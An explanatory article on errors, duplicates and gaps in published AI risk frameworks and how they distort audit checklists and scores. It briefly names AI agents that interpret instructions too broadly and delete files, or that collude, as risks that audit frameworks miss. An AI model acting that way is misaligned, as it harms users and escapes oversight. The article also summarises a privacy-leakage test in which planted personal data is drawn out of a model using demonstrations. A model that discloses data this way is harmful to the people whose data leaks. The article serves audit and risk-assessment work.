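# Errors and gaps in published AI risk frameworks and how they spread into audits

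## What AI risk frameworks are and how audits use them

An AI risk framework is a published document that lists the risks of AI systems, or the steps for managing them, for others to apply. Governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers write them. Many contain a taxonomy, a set of named and defined categories for sorting risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 such taxonomies now exist, and that almost all of them name risks but give no procedure for testing a real system.

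In an audit, an assessor evaluates an AI system or an organisation against stated criteria and records the findings. The assessor usually works through a checklist of questions or controls derived from one or more frameworks, so a mistake in a framework can pass into the checklist and affect what the audit finds or misses. Below, "defect" means a duplicated, missing, misplaced, wrongly sourced or badly defined element that can mislead someone who applies the document for a stated use.

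### The main kinds of document

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a catalogue of risks named in other documents, classified by cause and by domain of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiles it, and by mid-2026 it held more than 1,700 risks. People use it to look up risks or to check what other frameworks leave out, not as a set of rules to comply with. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the group's companion project on countermeasures, says the group compiles such lists because each source document "uses its own jargon and has gaps in coverage".

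The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, issues voluntary guidance. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which applies to any sector, describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published in July and usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, is a companion for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The Profile defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and pairs them with a long table of suggested actions.

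NIST is revising the 2023 framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from it. In August 2026 NIST still described the new version as in progress. NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a further profile, on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

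On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in documents other than statutes. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, so for now both terms cover the same systems, and nobody has to rewrite older contracts or regulations. The next day NIST updated its topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), which still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" by its old name.

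ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard, meaning a framework adopted by a recognised standards body. Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI and lists 38 controls in an annex. Accredited bodies can certify organisations against it. Dhiman (2026) stresses in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standard governs an organisation's processes, not the sale of any particular system. The definition of an unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law.

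The European Union adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The Act bans some practices and sets requirements for systems whose intended purpose appears on its high-risk lists, such as hiring or judging creditworthiness, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. The first bans applied from February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but Dhiman reports that negotiators agreed on an amending package, the Digital Omnibus, in May 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

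The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a self-assessment questionnaire written by an expert group convened by the European Commission. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) dates its first release to June 2019 and its last update to July 2020. Organisations fill it in online, and later questions can depend on earlier answers.

Other frameworks are written for assessors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, wrote one for examiners who judge how banks use AI (which it calls "SI", following the new usage). The framework has sections on privacy, testing and internal audit, and includes illustrative controls.

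### One risk, from name to finding

Galdon Clavell and colleagues match the leakage of personal data to entries in seven outside frameworks, including the MIT repository, the AI Act and NIST's Profile, where the category is named "Data Privacy". This matching can introduce a defect if a framework has no category for the problem or has two that both fit.

A definition follows the name. NIST's definition covers harm from the leakage, disclosure, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal or sensitive data. A longer passage later adds that a model may correctly infer facts about a person by combining scattered information. The short definition does not mention inference by name, so an assessor who copies only that version may never ask about it.

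Somebody then has to turn the definition into checklist questions. The Profile's table of actions helps with this by tagging each action with the risks it concerns, but the tags on one action look like a mistake. In action MS-2.10-001, NIST advises organisations to use red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, to see whether a model reveals personal information. The action is under the heading for privacy risk, but its tags are "Human-AI Configuration", "Information Integrity" and "Intellectual Property". Neither it nor the other two actions under that heading are tagged "Data Privacy". A team that builds its checklist by filtering the table for "Data Privacy" will therefore miss a test for leaks of personal information, while a team that goes through the table heading by heading will include it.

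Copying a framework into a checklist can introduce errors. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative extracted 831 countermeasures from 13 documents, the AI assistants its researchers tried sometimes missed items, merged several into one, or invented new ones. The researchers caught these errors by rechecking the documents by hand, but a company assembling a checklist in a hurry may miss them.

The answers can also be unreliable. Xia and colleagues examined 16 assessment frameworks collected in November 2022. Thirteen had step-by-step procedures, all based on questionnaires or checklists, so the results depended mainly on the assessors' judgement. A team that has never tested anything can honestly answer yes to a question such as "Do you protect personal data?" Where later questions depend on earlier answers, as in ALTAI, one wrong answer near the start can hide a relevant question.

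"Leakage" is too vague a term to test for. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, of the auditing company Eticas, separate it into three mechanisms. In disclosure, the model reveals to one party personal data that entered its working context from another. In memorisation, it repeats personal data from its training material. In cross-customer contamination, data passes between customers who share a system. Eticas has tests for the first two. Its method lists the third without a test, so readers can at least see the gap.

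The measure of disclosure is the share of trials in which planted personal data appears in the model's output. The paper's worked example uses published results from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, for email addresses and GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. With no demonstrations in the prompt, the model disclosed the data in 0% of trials, so an auditor who ran only that test would have recorded no leaks. The rate was 51% after one demonstration of a model disclosing such data and 84% after three.

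Eticas then rates the severity of the three rates on a scale from 0 to 5, giving them 1, 4 and 5. The top level starts at 60% for disclosure but at 30% for memorisation. Eticas reasons that people who typed in their own data have some awareness of the exposure, while people in the training data have none. A rate of 51% therefore gets a 4 for disclosure but would get a 5 for memorisation. Eticas calls these thresholds a first-pass calibration, and another firm could reasonably set them differently.

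The finding takes the worst of the three severities, which gives it grade E, the lowest. It is also labelled "systemic" because two of the three checks had a severity of 3 or above. Reporting the mean of the three rates, 45%, would have been a mistake because it hides that the model resisted a plain request but complied after a single example.

Mistakes can also happen after the audit. Eticas ran this example against version 2.0.0 of its taxonomy. In version 3.0.0, it broadened the category and renamed it "sensitive-information-leakage". The old identifier redirects to the new one, and Eticas records which version each audit used. Without that record, someone comparing this year's grade with last year's could be comparing two different risks.

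### A simple model of detection

The path suggests a rough model. An audit finds a problem only if the checklist lists it, the assessor understands the entry as its writers intended, and the assessor tests for it adequately:

P(found) = P(listed) × P(understood, if listed) × P(tested adequately, if listed and understood)

With invented probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.504, so the audit finds about half of the problems even though each rate is fairly high. Of 1,000 problems, 200 never reach the checklist, 240 reach it but the assessor misreads the entry, 56 get an inadequate test, and 504 end up in the findings.

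If an assessor misreads or badly tests an item in the framework, the audit report still lists that item, quite possibly as a pass, and a sceptical reader can ask how the assessor reached that result. But a risk that the framework omits won't appear in the report at all, even as a failed item.

Better testing cannot make up for a bad list. Even if the last factor rises to 1.0, the audit finds only 56% of problems. Adding auditors also helps less than one might expect if they share a checklist. If two auditors work independently from the same list, each has a 0.63 chance (0.7 × 0.9) of finding a problem that is on it, so the chance that at least one of them finds any given problem is 0.8 × (1 − 0.37²), or about 0.69. No number of auditors can push the figure above 0.8. If the misunderstanding comes from the framework's wording and not from the individual reader, the auditors share that as well,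 and the ceiling drops to 0.56. A defect in a widely copied framework can therefore do more damage than a careless auditor.

The model is crude. Experienced auditors notice problems that aren't on any list, and a problem missed under one heading may turn up under another. The model also counts every problem equally, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that in a regulated setting a single leak of identifying data may be serious regardless of the rate.

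### Defects and deliberate limits

Some gaps are deliberate. NIST limited the Profile to risks for which evidence existed at the time of writing, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The working group behind it considered only four subjects: governance, content provenance (tracing where content came from), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. NIST states both limits in the opening pages. The Profile serves a company that wants help with the generative AI of 2024, but an auditor who treats its twelve risks as a complete list for any AI system is misusing it and will miss some risks.

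We should therefore judge a gap by whether it misleads someone who uses the document for its stated purpose. The missing "Data Privacy" tag misleads users because the tags exist to connect actions with risks. Eticas left the empty slot in its method visible, so that gap doesn't mislead them.

A limit on a framework's scope that made sense in 2024 can mislead an auditor who takes it as current in late 2026. Dhiman compares the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and sees a widening gap between all three and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also observe that the major regulations predate the use of such agents.

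If NIST removes the references to misinformation from its framework as instructed, the revision will differ from the other cases. The omission will be deliberate and public, and NIST will not consider it a defect. It will still lower the first factor in the model for anyone who derives a checklist from the new text, and an auditor whose client needs a check on misinformation will have to get one from another source.

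## Duplicated, overlapping and mixed-up categories

A list of risk categories should be collectively exhaustive, meaning that every risk fits in a category, and mutually exclusive, meaning that no risk fits in more than one. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) includes both requirements in its definition of a taxonomy. Under that definition, a taxonomy has one or more dimensions, each with at least two possible values, and every object gets exactly one value on each dimension. A flat list of ten AI risks is the simplest case, with one dimension and ten values.

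Keeping categories distinct is harder than making a list exhaustive, which only requires an "other" category. Most of the problems below come from failing to keep categories distinct.

### When to stop building a taxonomy

Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed classifications, mostly of information systems and software, and judged that about a third had relied on intuition. Their alternative works in rounds. The researcher first settles what the taxonomy is for, because that decides which features matter. Someone who classifies computers by processing power will look at chips and memory, while someone who classifies them by how people use them will look at the interface. Each round then either groups real examples or starts from a concept and looks for examples of it. Besides satisfying the definition, the result has to meet eight objective conditions before the work stops:

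- The researcher has examined all the objects, or a representative sample.
- The last round merged or split no objects.
- The last round added no dimensions or values.
- The last round merged or split no dimensions or values.
- Every value has at least one object under it.
- No dimension repeats another.
- No value repeats another in the same dimension.
- No combination of values appears twice.

Five more conditions need judgement. The taxonomy should be concise, robust (detailed enough to tell objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Nickerson and colleagues, who invented the method, admit that conciseness and robustness can conflict. Researchers may choose which objective conditions to apply. In their demonstration, a taxonomy of mobile applications, Nickerson and colleagues used two of the eight, and neither was a check for duplicates. Eight years later, *An Update for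 Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers were applying the method inconsistently.

I would not carry every condition over to risks. An empty category is useless in a classification of existing apps, but a risk framework may need one for something that hasn't happened yet. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) studied the AI risks that companies mention in annual reports. To test its ten fixed categories, the study had a model give 96 passages labels of its own choosing. No theme emerged that matched four of the ten categories, including national security and environmental impact. Deleting those four because 96 passages didn't mention them would be a mistake. The study kept them and noted that the test had not validated them.

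### Duplicates, overlaps and mixed lists

The simplest defect is listing one risk under two names. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) complain in *The AI risk repository*, the published account of the MIT catalogue, that people use different words for identical concerns. Such duplicates are easy to produce. The free labelling in *The AI Risk Observatory* gave 107 labels for 96 passages, and many of the labels were minor variants of one another.

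Software catches some duplicates but misses others. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected risks from model cards, the descriptions that developers attach to AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Where a program scored two entries as close in both wording and meaning, the researchers kept only the longer one. That left 3,588 entries, and the researchers then removed about a fifth of them by hand as redundant, leaving 2,863.

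In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) built a 15-category taxonomy of the risks of AI agents at work. They compared meanings as well as wording, because a comparison of wording alone would miss the overlap between "skill erosion" and "deskilling". To compare meanings, they used a language model that gives similar texts similar coordinates. The average similarity between categories was 0.24, where 1 means identical, and they took this as a sign that the categories were distinct. But the average is the wrong number to look at. Fifteen categories make 105 pairs, so turning one typical pair into a perfect duplicate would raise the average by less than 0.01. The similarity of the closest pair would be more informative.

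Categories can also overlap in part, sharing some cases but not all. An earlier version of the MIT paper, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), *The AI Risk Repository*, acknowledges that its seven domains of risk are not mutually exclusive. For example, AI-generated disinformation fits under both "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors & misuse". The MIT researchers put each overlapping risk in the single most relevant category. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary.

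Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the repository's entries into the same seven domains, and its choices matched the MIT coding 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches weren't clearly errors. For example, one entry describes how AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The model filed it under misinformation and the MIT coders filed it under discrimination, and both choices seem defensible to me.

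This kind of overlap is accurate, since a fabricated video of a politician is both false information and misuse. It becomes a defect when a framework allows only one category per risk but has no rule for choosing it, or when users expect no overlap. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, describes the repository's 24 subdomains as "designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive". The 2024 paper said that many risks span several domains or subdomains. Someone who read only the later description would trust the boundaries too much.

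MIT's second taxonomy, which sorts risks by cause, does keep its categories separate, but it leaves many entries under "Other". It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether they do so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after deployment. Anything ambiguous or relevant to both answers goes under "Other". In the 2025 update of the paper, that category held 20% of entries for who causes the risk, 31% for intent and 25% for timing.

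The remaining defect is mixing different kinds of thing in one list. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of a catalogue that lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side. They call discriminatory outcomes a risk (an abstract harm), dataset bias a mechanism (a way the harm appears) and lack of team diversity a root cause. All three could apply to one hiring tool that rejects too many disabled applicants. An auditor needs to tell them apart because she measures outcomes, probes mechanisms and recommends changes to causes. If the three are equal items on a checklist, the company can pass one by hiring a more diverse team while the tool keeps rejecting the same people.

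In Nickerson and colleagues' terms, the catalogue combines three dimensions into one. If it had separate columns for harm, mechanism and cause, the hiring tool would have an entry in each, and nobody would have to choose between them.

Eticas, the company behind this example, sells audits and is promoting its own taxonomy, so it has a commercial interest in finding that most other taxonomies confuse these things. It keeps most of its list of mechanisms private, so outsiders can't check how clean its own separation is. That separation may not be very clean, since the paper gives "unrepresentative training data" as an example of a cause just before calling "dataset bias" a mechanism, and the two are nearly the same thing.

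People with nothing to sell also support the basic distinction, though. Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies because they could not fit broad causes and specific hazards into one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides AI incident taxonomies into those that classify why something happened and those that classify what harm it did. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's risk atlas as sorting risks by origin and MIT's domain taxonomy as sorting them by consequence.

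Even after the split, MIT's domain taxonomy mixes causes with consequences. "Competitive dynamics" is a subdomain alongside "Environmental harm", but it is defined as developers racing one another and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems, which is a cause of other entries on the list. A doctor in the study by La Malfa and colleagues had the same problem with a case of wrongly prescribed medication, where she found that MIT's categories highlighted the technical failure rather than the danger to patients.

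### How duplicates change a score

Suppose a checklist has ten pass-or-fail items, and three describe the same privacy risk in different words. System A fails those three and passes the rest, so it scores 70%. Merging the duplicates leaves eight items, of which A passes seven, raising its score to 87.5%.

System B passes on privacy but fails two of the other items. It scores 8 out of 10 (80%) on the original list and 6 out of 8 (75%) on the merged one. The duplicates lower A's score by 17.5 points and raise B's by 5, so a customer choosing the higher score would buy B using the original list and A using the merged one.

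The duplicates act as hidden weights, raising privacy from 12.5% of the score to 30% and lowering every other item from 12.5% to 10%. If privacy deserves 30%, the checklist's writer should set that weight openly and defend it.

Three privacy items aren't always duplicates, because a model can pass a test for disclosure and fail one for memorisation. Galdon Clavell and colleagues recommend splitting a category if assessing it takes two different methods, and merging two categories if auditors would always test them together. This rule suits a company planning tests, but it doesn't determine how much each item should count, because a harm that needs three test methods isn't therefore three times as serious.

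Partial overlaps distort scores less predictably than duplicates do. If a data breach fits under both "privacy" and "security", one assessor may record one failure and another may record two, so the same system scores 9 or 8 out of 10 on the same evidence. Lists that mix harms with mechanisms have this problem too, since one biased hiring tool can fail both the item for the harm and the item for the mechanism.

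Duplicate checks have little effect under some scoring rules. Eticas grades a risk by its worst result, so counting the same result three times does not change the grade. Duplicates matter more for its "systemic" label, which depends on how many checks went badly. A repeated check could make an isolated problem look widespread.

### Measuring whether people agree

If categories are clear, people working separately should put the same risk in the same place. Raw agreement exaggerates their success, since two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

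κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two assessors each decide which of the same 100 risks belong under "privacy".

| | B: privacy | B: not privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A: privacy | 20 | 10 |
| A: not privacy | 5 | 65 |

A and B agree on 85 of the 100 cases. A chose "privacy" 30% of the time and B 25%. If both had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "privacy" in 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of cases and on "not privacy" in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, or 60% in total. So κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

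Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two researchers labelled sentences from US companies' annual filings. They agreed on 95.5% of sentences about whether a reputational risk was present and on 90% about legal risks, but kappa was lower for reputational risks (0.75) than for legal ones (0.80). These figures imply a chance agreement of about 82% for reputational risks and 50% for legal ones. Chance agreement would reach 82% if the same answer, yes or no, made up 90% of each researcher's labels.

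The most direct recent evidence on the MIT categories comes from a study by Saeri and colleagues of what 200 of the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks. People independently coded a sample of 500 passages from company documents. Kappa between pairs of human coders ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 for whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. To measure agreement on which of the 24 risks a passage acknowledged, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two coders share divided by the number of different labels they use between them. If one coder chooses "discrimination" and "fraud" and the other only "fraud", the similarity is 0.5. Average similarity between human coders ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, without correction for chance.

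That is a lot of disagreement for researchers using a shared taxonomy. Vague corporate prose may have caused some of it, but the study can't separate that effect from the effect of unclear categories. The language model that did the first round of coding agreed with the humans somewhat more than they agreed with one another, which suggests that it coded no worse than they did but doesn't make the categories any clearer.

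Harms may be easier to classify than the failures behind them. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labelled 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. The paper describes their agreement as acceptable for categories of harm but only moderate for modes of failure. I suspect coders can usually read in an incident report who got hurt, but have to infer what went wrong inside the system.

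In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three classes. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69, but values for individual pairs of raters and categories were as low as 0.46. A company hires one auditor or perhaps two, so this variation matters to it as much as the average.

Some studies report much higher figures, usually after preparation that an ordinary user of a framework wouldn't get:

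- For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), two annotators first practised on 100 reports of coding-agent failures. Their kappas against the lead author's labels were then 0.93 and 1.00, on sets of 30 and 39 reports.
- For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used four broad causes and a rulebook that the researchers had revised after a pilot. Kappa was 0.89 on 31 incidents, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00.
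- For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and one other expert agreed on all 20 incidents. Even if they really disagreed on 14% of cases, they would get 20 matches in a row about one time in twenty.

So trained people with written rules can apply a small taxonomy consistently. This is weak evidence that an assessor would be as consistent when filling in a spreadsheet from a downloaded framework, without that training or those rules.

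Measured agreement between raters also depends on the formula used. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. They gave the same score on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa is 0.53 if every disagreement counts equally, 0.63 if small ones count less, and 0.74 under the weighting the researchers chose in advance. The paper reports all three values and the raw counts.

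Kappa is also unreliable when one label dominates. If one annotator gives every item the same label, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is zero, even if the other annotator gives almost every item that label too. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, although the annotators agreed on most items.

People can also agree on how to classify a risk because the categories are too coarse. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to each classify five workplace risks under three taxonomies. With MIT's domains, 52% of the answers were "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The researchers were promoting a rival taxonomy, and all the risks concerned AI agents, so some concentration in one category was likely. Still, workers rarely said that no category fitted, so a count of successful classifications would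 not have revealed the problem. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether incident categories can be exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

Agreement between assessors is only indirect evidence of how likely an assessor is to understand an entry as its writers intended, because two assessors can share a misreading. That likelihood is the second factor in the earlier detection model.

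### Duplicates kept on purpose

A catalogue may have good reasons to keep duplicates. Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk in their repository as its source presented it, to avoid imposing their own interpretation. Merging all the entries that looked alike would have hidden what each framework claimed and combined some risks that were different. Galdon Clavell and colleagues think the repository is too large and too mixed for planning an audit, but they agree that this is not a flaw in a review of other people's frameworks. Someone searching it for privacy risks loses a few minutes to repeated entries, but that is better than missing a risk.

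Giving one item several labels can also be correct. Labeling an incident as both fraud and privacy, for example, helps someone searching for incidents that involve both. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, offers several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues see less harm in this than in conflicting legal definitions, which determine what a company has to report.

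The defence fails once somebody adds up the entries. A pass rate, an average or a ranking by frequency counts each entry separately, which the catalogue's compilers never intended. In the 2025 update, 9% of the MIT repository's entries concerned lack of capability or robustness, and fewer than 1% concerned AI welfare. Those figures reflect how often frameworks discuss each topic, so an auditor who used them as weights would treat a risk as more serious because more documents repeat it.

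*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* removed repeated reports of the same incident, which would have distorted its frequency counts, but let each remaining incident carry several labels. A checklist can work the same way if its writer keeps the original wordings, links those that mean the same thing to one identifier, and scores that identifier once. Because a finding can carry several labels, the label totals may add up to more than the number of findings, and auditors should warn readers of this in the report.

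## Missing categories and how to measure them

Finding a missing category requires checking the framework against an outside list of risks, whereas duplicates can be found by comparing the framework's own entries. The usual measure is coverage, the share of risks on a reference list that the framework mentions. This measure can only be as good as the reference list, and several recent studies use the same one, the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

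### How MIT built its reference list

In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues began searching for documents that propose a broad classification of AI risks. They found 17,288 records through databases, citations and expert suggestions. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that used their decisions to rank the remaining records by likely relevance, and they stopped after 7,945 records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and readers have since proposed another 122, of which the team accepted 31, bringing the total to 74.

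The team nearly missed an important paper because the software ranked it too low. They had named four papers that the software had to find before they would stop, and one of them was still several thousand places down the queue when the other stopping rules were met. A different model ranked it in the top two. The team noticed the problem only because they already knew about the paper.

The team extracted 1,725 entries from the 74 documents. To sort them, it started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas, and revised it wherever entries did not fit. The most common entries that did not fit concerned safety failures, security vulnerabilities, and races between developers or other failures of governance. After several rounds of revision, the taxonomy had seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the team could place 87% of the entries in it.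 The rest were too vague or were not risks.

This method finds categories that one author overlooked, but it can't find a risk that none of the 74 documents mentions. The team also excluded documents that were not in English or that covered a single sector or a single kind of risk, such as a taxonomy of medical AI risks or a paper only about the welfare of AI systems. The coverage figures therefore describe broad frameworks in English, which are a small part of what people have written about AI risk.

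### What the frameworks leave out

The fourth version of the MIT AI Risk Repository appeared in December 2025. Its *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine new frameworks and about 200 new entries. According to Slattery and colleagues, the average framework mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20.

Only two of the documents (3%) mention AI welfare and rights, meaning how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient. About five (7%) mention multi-agent risks, such as collusion between AI systems or a failure that spreads from one to the next, up from 5% in the previous version. A single reviewer coded each risk, so one person's decisions can change these small shares considerably. If the reviewer had put the relevant entries from one document in another category, the share for AI welfare would have halved.

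MIT's own publications disagree on some details:

- The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page gives 74 frameworks and more than 1,700 risks, which matches the journal paper. The December announcement also gives more than 1,700 risks, but its closing description still has the old totals of 65 frameworks and 1,600 risks.
- The 2025 update of the earlier paper by Slattery and colleagues gives the best coverage at the time as 19 of 24 subdomains and prints this as 70%. It is 79%.
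- Subdomain 4.2 is fraud and scams on the website but cyberattacks and weapons in the journal paper, and 4.3 is the reverse. An auditor who records only the number could tick off the wrong risk.

Laws and policies have similar gaps. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a collaboration between the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a language model to sort more than 950 AI governance documents from the AGORA collection. Governance failure, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency were the most covered subdomains, while AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort were the least covered. A related analysis by the MIT AI Risk Repository also places power centralisation and environmental harm among the five least covered.

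The researchers chose the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is too few to show how well it recognises a subdomain that rarely appears. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) extends the work to more than 1,000 documents, but adding documents doesn't help a classifier recognise the subdomains it misses.

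### Rare risks can be important

A risk can become common in documents because it is old, it is easy to test, or one framework copied it from another, and none of these makes it serious.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on the 24 subdomains, conducted in late 2025 to compare frequency with importance. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what others wrote, and may then change their answers. The table lists the five risks that the experts rated most severe and the share of documents that mention each, from the 2025 update by Slattery and colleagues.

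| Risk | Documents that mention it | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Estimated chance of catastrophic harm, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 57% | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 37% | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Competitive dynamics, the race between developers, appears in about a fifth of the documents and accounts for 1% of entries. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents, more than any other subdomain, but isn't among the five most severe.

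I would not use these numbers as audit weights. They are averages of experts' opinions about what would happen if companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. "Catastrophic" covers two very different thresholds, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, and some experts may have been thinking mainly of money. The five severity scores are also within 0.05 points of one another. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity. Still, the survey shows that a rarely mentioned risk can worry experts a great deal.

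Almost every framework omits AI welfare, and so did the severity scale meant to judge its importance. None of the scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, and the researchers left AI welfare out of the main charts.

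### Coverage maps and completeness checks

Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish two ways of comparing a taxonomy with other frameworks. A coverage map has a row for each of the taxonomy's categories and a column for each outside framework, and each cell records whether the two match. A completeness check starts from an outside list and tests whether the taxonomy has a place for each item.

Suppose a taxonomy contains only privacy, bias and security. Its author maps it to ten well-known frameworks and finds a match in every cell, but the map has no row for environmental harm because the author never thought of it. Checking the taxonomy against any list that includes environmental harm would reveal the gap.

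Eticas checked its own taxonomy for completeness against the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. It chose the Profile because the list is short and fixed, sorts risks in a similar way, and comes from an authority with no ties to Eticas. The taxonomy covered seven of the twelve risks directly and four partly, but did not cover intellectual property.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that testing a system can't settle copyright and patent questions. They cover leaks of proprietary information under "sensitive-information-leakage", and advise users to find another framework for the rest instead of relying on a weak match. I think that is the right choice for a company that tests systems, because a client worried about a copyright lawsuit at least knows to look elsewhere.

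Coverage is 58% without the four partial matches and 92% with them. Eticas judged the matches itself, and outsiders can repeat only part of the exercise because Eticas publishes only 32 of its 70 subcategories.

The choice of outside list matters more. NIST's 2024 Profile is about generative AI, and Eticas's coverage map matches nothing in it to Eticas's category for AI agents. Eticas could therefore have left out agents and still scored seven, four and one. Checking against MIT's 24 subdomains would have shown whether Eticas covers multi-agent risks, AI welfare and competition between developers, none of which are on NIST's list.

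### The gap on AI agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues' coverage map compares their categories with 18 other frameworks. The EU AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework match the category for AI agents only weakly, and ISO/IEC 42001 and the Council of Europe's AI convention don't match it at all. Most of the strong matches are documents written specifically about agents, such as the standard AIUC-1 and a list of security risks published by OWASP, a software security organisation.

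They attribute the gaps to timing, since laws and standards take years to negotiate, while agents went from novelty to common product in about eighteen months. An auditor who works only from the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 will find no specific item for an agent that interprets an instruction too broadly and deletes files, or for a group of agents whose conflicting goals produce behaviour that none of them intended.

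Two cells in the map look wrong, though. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that only the purpose-built documents and IBM's risk atlas cover agents directly, and that all date from 2025 or later. Yet their table also lists a strong match for AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks drawn from regulations and company policies. It lists no match for the MIT repository, even though MIT's multi-agent subdomain includes conflict, collusion and cascading failures, much like Eticas's own group "Multi-agent Integrity". These errors don't affect the finding about laws, but the MIT one shows that an empty cell can mean nobody recorded the match.

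A law can also apply to agents even where a cell is empty. The AI Act's duties on risk management and human oversight apply to a high-risk hiring system whether or not it is an agent. But the Act lacks detail about how agents fail, so the auditor has to supply it. Gardhouse and Oueslati, whom Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite, go further and call the Act "not ready for agents".

### What AI companies' own frameworks omit

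Since 2024, leading AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They gave reasons for each of the 780 scores and suggested an improvement for each.

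Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so competitors' frameworks already contain much of what a typical framework lacks.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (reducing risks) | 21% | 54% |
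| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

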